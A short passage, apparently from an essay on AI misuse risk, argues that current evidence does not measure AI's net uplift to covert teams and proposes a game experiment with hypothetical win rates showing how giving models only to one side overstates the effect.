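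None of this evidence measures the net effect. OpenAI's referrals have no baseline, and Juelich's study did not measure the added risk of discovery. Researchers could come closer to measuring it by running the proposed game for teams of strangers and sometimes giving a model to the opponent who reads the intercepted messages. Teams might win 20 percent of games when neither side has a model, 40 percent when only the team has one, and 25 percent when both do. A trial that gave models only to the teams would then show AI doubling their success, even though it would raise their success by only a quarter if the opponent had a model too.
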